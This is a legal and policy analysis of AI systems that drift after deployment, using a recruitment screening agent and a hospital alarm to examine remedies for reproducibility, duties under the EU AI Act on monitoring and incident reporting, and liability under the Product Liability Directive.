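Ferrario and Hatherley describe several ways users can end up without information they can use. The company may never have recorded the relevant information, or it may be in a file that users cannot reach in time. It may also be available but too technical to help. A recruiter told that the supplier had "updated the model weights" would still not know the reason for the extra 0.4 points.

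They give the example of a hospital system that helps doctors decide whether to transfer stroke patients. An update slightly improves its overall performance but changes its advice for some elderly patients. Four days later, a doctor who does not know about the change keeps under observation a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its assessed limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

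Their proposal to tell users only about changes above a threshold can be written as a rule. Let m(t₀) be the system's measured results at release and m(tᵢ) its results after update i. The provider informs users if

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε,

where Δ measures the distance between the two sets of results and ε is the threshold. Suppose the screening agent's accuracy goes from 0.86 to 0.87, and its ratio of selection rates from 0.97 to 0.92. Adding up the absolute changes gives 0.06, so with a threshold of 0.05 the vendor would tell the recruiters. In the stroke example, doctors would see a one-line notice on the screen they already use, and auditors would get a fuller record.

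The rule depends heavily on what m contains. In the earlier example of a replaced language model, accuracy stayed at 86%, but 160 of 1,000 test applicants got a different result. If m contained only accuracy, the distance would be zero and nobody would hear about the change. The vendor should therefore also include the share of test applicants whose result changed.

The rule also applies only when the provider releases an update, but the agent's notes change without one. The vendor could apply it every month instead, but a notice to recruiters in July would do little for someone rejected in March, though the record behind the notice would at least date the change.

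### What each remedy restores and costs

| Remedy | What it restores | What it cannot restore | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshots of notes, instructions and tools | The vendor's own part of the agent | The hosted model and outside services | Copies that may contain personal data |
| Recorded model and tool responses | Exact playback of what happened | What would have happened otherwise | Keeping the full text of applications |
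| A fixed version of the hosted model | Statistical reruns until the model retires | Exact repetition, or anything after retirement | Going without newer models for a while |
| An open model on the vendor's own server | Reruns for as long as the vendor keeps the files | Outside services, and the model's true reasons | Equipment, staff and perhaps a weaker model |
| Limits on memory | A simpler agent with fewer possible causes | A retired model | An agent that learns less about recruiters' needs |

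Snapshots and recorded responses are the obvious place to start, because they require few resources and without them it may be impossible to establish even what happened. Privacy is the main difficulty. The recording tool in *Chronicle* (2026) removes sensitive values before it writes to the log. That suits many agents, but here it could remove the graduation years needed to test whether they affected a score. It would be better to keep such details in the separate file that links each record to a name and a CV.

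Companies that serve many customers at once lose server capacity when they make exact reruns possible. *CoRun* (2026) reports that making results independent of other requests cuts a server's output by up to 74%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives an overhead of about 34% for a newer version of such methods. Qi and colleagues got the overhead of their method below 1% compared with ordinary processing, but only with the hardware, software and number of requests per batch all fixed.

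A recruitment vendor has a much easier task. With 5,000 applications a month and five model calls for each, its agent makes about 35 calls an hour. The vendor could process them one at a time on its own server. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a model run this way with a fixed seed repeats its output exactly. Speed would hardly matter, so the vendor would mainly need to check whether an open model ranks applicants well enough.

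Limiting memory may be the most cost-effective measure. If the scoring call received only the application, the instructions and the competency profile, no recruiter's remark could affect a score. A replay would involve one call instead of a whole session, and an investigator would have far fewer possible causes to test. The agent could still use its notes to book interviews. The vendor would lose some of the benefit of memory, because recruiters would have to add a real need for weekend staff to the written criteria, where the vendor can test it.

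A vendor that stays with a hosted model should run its tests before the provider retires the model. Over six months the agent scores 30,000 applications. If a tenth of them fall just below the cut-off, the vendor could repeat the scoring call for each of those 3,000 applicants twenty times with the notes and twenty times without. The 120,000 calls would cost $2,400 at two cents each, and the vendor would have the results on file when a complaint arrived in September.

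## Duties and liability once a change is found

Suppose the vendor of the screening agent runs its monthly test on 3 July 2028 and finds that the ratio of selection rates between older and younger applicants has fallen from 0.97 to 0.80. A repeat gives the same result. The only known difference from January is the notes file, which now contains several remarks about weekend work. The AI Act then gives the vendor and the retailer these duties:

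| Duty | Who | When it arises | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and analyse performance data (Article 72) | Vendor | From release onwards | Continuous |
| Suspend use, and tell the vendor and the authority (Article 26(5)) | Retailer | It has reason to think the agent may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | Without undue delay |
| Repair, disable, withdraw or recall the agent (Article 20) | Vendor | It has reason to think the agent does not comply | Immediately |
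| Carry out a new conformity assessment (Article 43(4)) | Vendor | The change is a substantial modification | None stated |
| Report a serious incident (Article 73) | Vendor | A link between the agent and the incident is at least reasonably likely | 15 days at most in ordinary cases |

### Monitoring and suspension

In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, the purpose of post-market monitoring is to find any need to "immediately apply" corrective or preventive action. A vendor that tests every month but reads the results once a year would not achieve that purpose. The monitoring plan is part of the vendor's technical documentation, so an authority can compare the tests the vendor promised with the tests it ran.

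The retailer has to monitor the agent "on the basis of the instructions for use", so its duty is only as thorough as the vendor's instructions. If they don't include comparing age groups, the retailer can argue that it did enough by watching for crashes and obvious errors. The vendor should therefore specify which figures to watch, how often to check them and whom to call.

To suspend the agent, the retailer needs only a reason to think that normal use may create a risk, not proof. The vendor's July results would provide that reason. But without the agent, recruiters who spend four minutes on each of 5,000 applications would need about 333 hours a month, or two full-time staff, so the retailer will be tempted to wait for a clearer result. It could probably keep using the agent to book interviews, since the risk comes from the ranking.

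Uuk notes that certain deployers must also update their fundamental-rights impact assessment if relevant elements change during use. A city council that used the agent would probably have this duty, but an ordinary retailer would not.

### Repair or reassessment

Article 20 lets the vendor choose among several corrective actions. One is a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling the software's use, so no one has to send it back. The vendor must also inform the deployers concerned. If it has other customers, it should test their copies too, since each copy has its own notes file.

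The vendor then decides whether it needs a new conformity assessment. It can presumably avoid one by emptying the notes file. To keep the agent as it is in July, it needs a new assessment, which the agent is unlikely to pass because the ratio has fallen.

A third option is to write a filter that stops the agent from recording remarks about availability. This is probably the best long-term repair, but the filter is also an unplanned change, and Article 3(23) has no exception for repairs. The vendor would have to check that the filter leaves the January evidence intact. It can disable the notes altogether right away and keep them off while it tests the filter properly.

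Whatever the vendor decides, it should write down its reasons, because an authority can ask it to demonstrate compliance.

Article 20 also does not address people whom the agent has already ranked. Suppose 1,000 older people apply each month and 30% of younger applicants reach the shortlist. If the shortlisting rate for older applicants is 0.80 times the rate for younger ones, instead of 0.97 times, about fifty fewer older people are shortlisted each month. The vendor has to correct the system and tell the retailer, but the article does not require either company to contact those applicants or look at their applications again.

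### When drift is a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. The last category has no minimum scale, so a single job rejection that violates the EU's ban on age discrimination in hiring could qualify.

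The July test does not establish a breach, because the test applicants never wanted a job. The vendor and the retailer have to look at real applicants. The retailer might also justify a preference for weekend availability as a genuine need of the job, in which case the effect on older applicants may be lawful.

The European Commission published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, with a reporting template, and took comments until 7 November. It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. The draft would bring many cases of drift within the definition of a serious incident. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the draft treats significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes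 Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) adds that an indirect causal link is enough, and that the examples include a discriminatory selection procedure. On that view, the recruiter's approval of each shortlist does not break the causal link between the agent and the rejection.

The draft gives August 2026 as the starting date for the reporting duty, but *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), confirms that the duty now starts together with the other high-risk rules.

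The vendor must report as soon as it establishes a link between the agent and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that harms people across several member states. The report is due on 18 July if the vendor counts from the July test, or on 25 July if it counts from 10 July, when it finishes checking real applicants. The earlier date is safer, and the vendor can meet it by sending an incomplete report first, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains.

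If the retailer finds the incident first, it must immediately tell the vendor and then the authority. If it cannot reach the vendor, the retailer takes on the reporting duty. An authority that receives a report about fundamental rights must inform the public bodies that protect those rights, which here would include the national equality body.

### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After a serious incident, the vendor has to investigate. Under Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act, it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but the article does not require their permission.

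This rule works well for a machine that stays the same until somebody changes it, but the screening agent keeps changing as long as recruiters use it. After another week of use, it may have replaced the original remark about weekends with a summary of several remarks. Testing the live agent would add more notes to its file. Emptying the file is the quickest repair, but it removes the best evidence of the cause.

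The vendor could argue that emptying the file is corrective action under Article 20, not an investigation, so the restriction doesn't apply. The wording gives some support to this, but it would make the restriction easy to avoid. The vendor can satisfy both articles by doing things in this order:

1. The retailer stops the agent, which it may have to do anyway.
2. The vendor copies the notes file with its earlier versions, the instructions, the permissions and the logs.
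3. It tells the authority what it intends to change.
4. It repairs the agent, and tests possible causes only on the copies.

The first two steps might take an hour, so doing them first need not delay the repair much. The vendor does need access to the retailer's computers, or a contact there who can make the copies.

The restriction leaves two gaps. It applies to the provider of the high-risk system, so it does not stop the company that supplies the language model from retiring the old version during the inquiry. It also starts too late for an agent that clears its notes every month. The vendor should save a copy of the notes before each clearing, because it may not discover an incident until they are gone.

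### What the applicant can ask for

The 57-year-old woman whom the retailer turned down in March can ask for an explanation under Article 86. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. As the deployer, the retailer must provide the explanation, although the vendor knows more about the agent.

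She can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the agent's role and of the main elements of the decision. The retailer could give her scores, her total and the cut-off, and add that a recruiter approved a shortlist that left her out. This may be enough under the article, though it would not explain why the model scored her low on weekend availability, which the retailer may be unable to establish. But if the retailer already knows that the notes lowered older applicants' scores, an answer that omits this fact is hard to call meaningful.

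Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. Its main use is probably in cases like the applicant's, where a person makes the final decision, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions focus on decisions made without human involvement. Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation. The applicant also has to ask for it, and she has no obvious way of knowing that the agent had drifted.

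### Who checks, and what a breach costs

The vendor assesses its agent, decides whether a change is substantial and judges whether an incident is serious. The national market surveillance authority normally becomes involved only after release. It can examine a system it has reason to think is risky and order a correction, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority.

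The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes incident reporting as the core of the EU's surveillance of AI after release. If that is right, the system depends heavily on companies reporting themselves. According to Uuk, signatories of an open letter to EU leaders see a similar problem in the rules for the most capable models. They object that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

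Under Article 99, breaches of the main duties of providers and deployers can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit. Suppose the vendor has a turnover of €20 million and the retailer €2 billion:

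| Breach | Most the vendor could pay | Most the retailer could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | €600,000 | €60 million |
| Misleading an authority | €200,000 | €20 million |

The first row covers a vendor that fails to correct its agent or skips a required assessment, and a retailer that does not suspend use. The article does not list Articles 72, 73 and 86, but an authority could still penalize poor monitoring or reporting as a failure of the vendor's quality-management system, which must include procedures for both. The penalty for refusing an explanation depends on national law.

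Authorities also have to consider whether the company reported the breach itself, so reporting early helps a vendor. But for a vendor with few customers and no complaints, the chance of an inspection probably matters more than the maximum fine.

### Compensation, and the harm that product liability leaves out

Fines go to the state, and the AI Act gives the rejected applicant no right to compensation. The EU's new rules on compensation for faulty products are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It covers products released after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.

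The directive makes manufacturers liable without fault, so an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. Software counts as a product even if customers only use it online. A recital treats providers under the AI Act as manufacturers.

However, the directive compensates only for death and personal injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that is not used for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Under another recital, discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. The applicant therefore cannot claim under the directive for lost wages, or merely because the agent marked her down for her age. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents in general, stating that a company that sells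 one under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money that the agent loses.

She has a better claim under national equality law, usually against the retailer as the employer. Under the EU rules behind that law, once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. The retailer could then try to recover its costs from the vendor under their contract.

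Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. That argument is weak for the rejected applicant, because the Act lets her request an explanation and file a complaint but doesn't provide compensation.

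### Updates and continued learning

The directive matters much more for the ward alarm that monitors patients after surgery in Schnurr's hospital case. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after release. It loses this defence if the defect comes from something within its control, such as software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. A manufacturer that can still send updates keeps control of the product.

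Behavioural drift gets similar treatment. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to a recital in the European Union's text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The difference between an update and drift, which is awkward under the AI Act, therefore matters little to an injured patient as long as the manufacturer keeps control of the product.

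The manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was in its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. A vendor that never checked for drift could not rely on its ignorance if published methods would have detected the drift.

### How a missing log can count against the vendor

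Suppose the alarm's vendor releases it in September 2028, after the AI Act's rules for medical devices begin to apply. The alarm does not log the risk scores it receives or the threshold it sets from them. In May 2030, after an update to the risk score, an 84-year-old patient deteriorates. The alarm sounds forty minutes late, and she suffers lasting brain damage.

She sues the alarm's vendor. Once she presents enough to make her claim plausible, such as the ward's record of her blood pressure and the time of the alarm, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require the vendor to compile new documents and present them in an understandable form. But the vendor cannot say which threshold applied that night.

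Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. The directive's recitals give the example of a product that lacks the means to log its operation as the law requires. Article 12 of the AI Act is such a requirement, but the amended Act lets the Commission limit it for medical devices where device law already gives equal protection.

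The claimant must still establish that the defect caused her brain damage. A court presumes the link when the damage is typical of the defect, but brain damage is not a typical result of a missing log. She may be able to rely on another rule, which requires the court to presume the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the link is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works to prove this difficulty.

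Hospital records could show that likelihood. Suppose the alarm was late for 15% of deteriorating patients over eighty before the update and for 45% after it. If the patients were otherwise alike and the update prevented no late alarms, then 30 of every 45 late alarms, or two in three, would not have been late without it. This makes it likely that the changed threshold delayed her alarm, but she also has to show that an earlier alarm would probably have prevented the damage.

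The vendor may rebut each presumption. The best evidence would be a record that the threshold had not changed for this patient, but the vendor failed to log that information.

The result is less clear if the alarm kept logs but the vendor deleted them after the AI Act's six-month minimum, because the product had the means to log and the vendor cannot disclose what it no longer has. The patient might still rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue, so a vendor that keeps logs for only six months may have none left to defend itself with.

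The alarm's vendor might also blame the company that updated the risk score. The directive makes this difficult, because courts must consider the foreseeable effects of connected products, and another party's conduct does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the patient. If both products were defective, the patient could claim the full amount from either company. But the vendor may find it hard to show that the updated score was defective, because it was more accurate than the old one.

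### Two uses of "substantial modification"

Both laws use the term "substantial modification", but with different consequences:

| | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a change substantial | An unforeseen effect on compliance, or a modified purpose | The test in the relevant safety law; if that sets no threshold, an unforeseen change in performance, purpose or type that also alters or increases the hazard |
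| Effect on the original company | A new conformity assessment | A new ten-year period for claims |
| Effect on another company that makes the change | It takes over the provider's duties | It is liable as a manufacturer, except for defects in parts that the change did not affect |
| Effect of a smaller update | No new assessment | The manufacturer stays liable, but the ten years do not restart |

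For a high-risk AI system, the directive presumably uses the AI Act's definition, since the Act is product-safety law. For an office agent that is not high-risk, the fallback test may apply. That test closely follows the one in the *Blue Guide*.

If the hospital's engineers rewrite the alarm's thresholds without the vendor's consent, the hospital can become liable as a manufacturer. If they change the thresholds through a settings screen that the vendor supplied for this purpose, the vendor has arguably authorised the change and remains liable. A contract between the hospital and the vendor cannot limit either one's liability to the patient.

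In the directive, which is closely related to the AI Act, EU lawmakers also accepted that drift can count as a modification even when nobody modified the system. A recital refers to a substantial modification "due to the continuous learning of an AI system", and treats the modified product as released when the modification actually happens. This does not settle the meaning of the AI Act.

The date of a substantial modification can decide whether a patient can still claim. Claims over the original alarm normally expire in September 2038, ten years after release, although the limit is 25 years for injuries slow to appear. If the vendor substantially modified the alarm in March 2031, the period for the modified version runs until March 2041. A patient injured by the alarm in 2039 can therefore claim only if the 2031 change was substantial. A new conformity assessment from 2031 would be useful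 evidence for the patient, which gives the vendor another reason to call a change minor. If the alarm drifted instead, both sides would have to argue about when the modification happened.

### National law

Member states must have national laws implementing the directive in force by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the date. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

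Some countries have acted since then. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), an article on a German technology site, describes the new rules as covering apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. In Austria, consultation on a draft law ended on 12 November, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported five days before the deadline that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

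The national versions will also differ, even though the directive generally forbids stricter or looser rules. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, an exclusion the directive allows. Finland and Sweden also propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could help patients benefit from the presumptions. The directive does not expressly allow this change in wording, so courts may have to decide whether it is valid.

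If a state is late in transposing the directive, an injured patient there cannot normally sue a private company on the basis of the directive alone. Courts would apply the existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. That may not be enough if the old law does not clearly treat software as a product.
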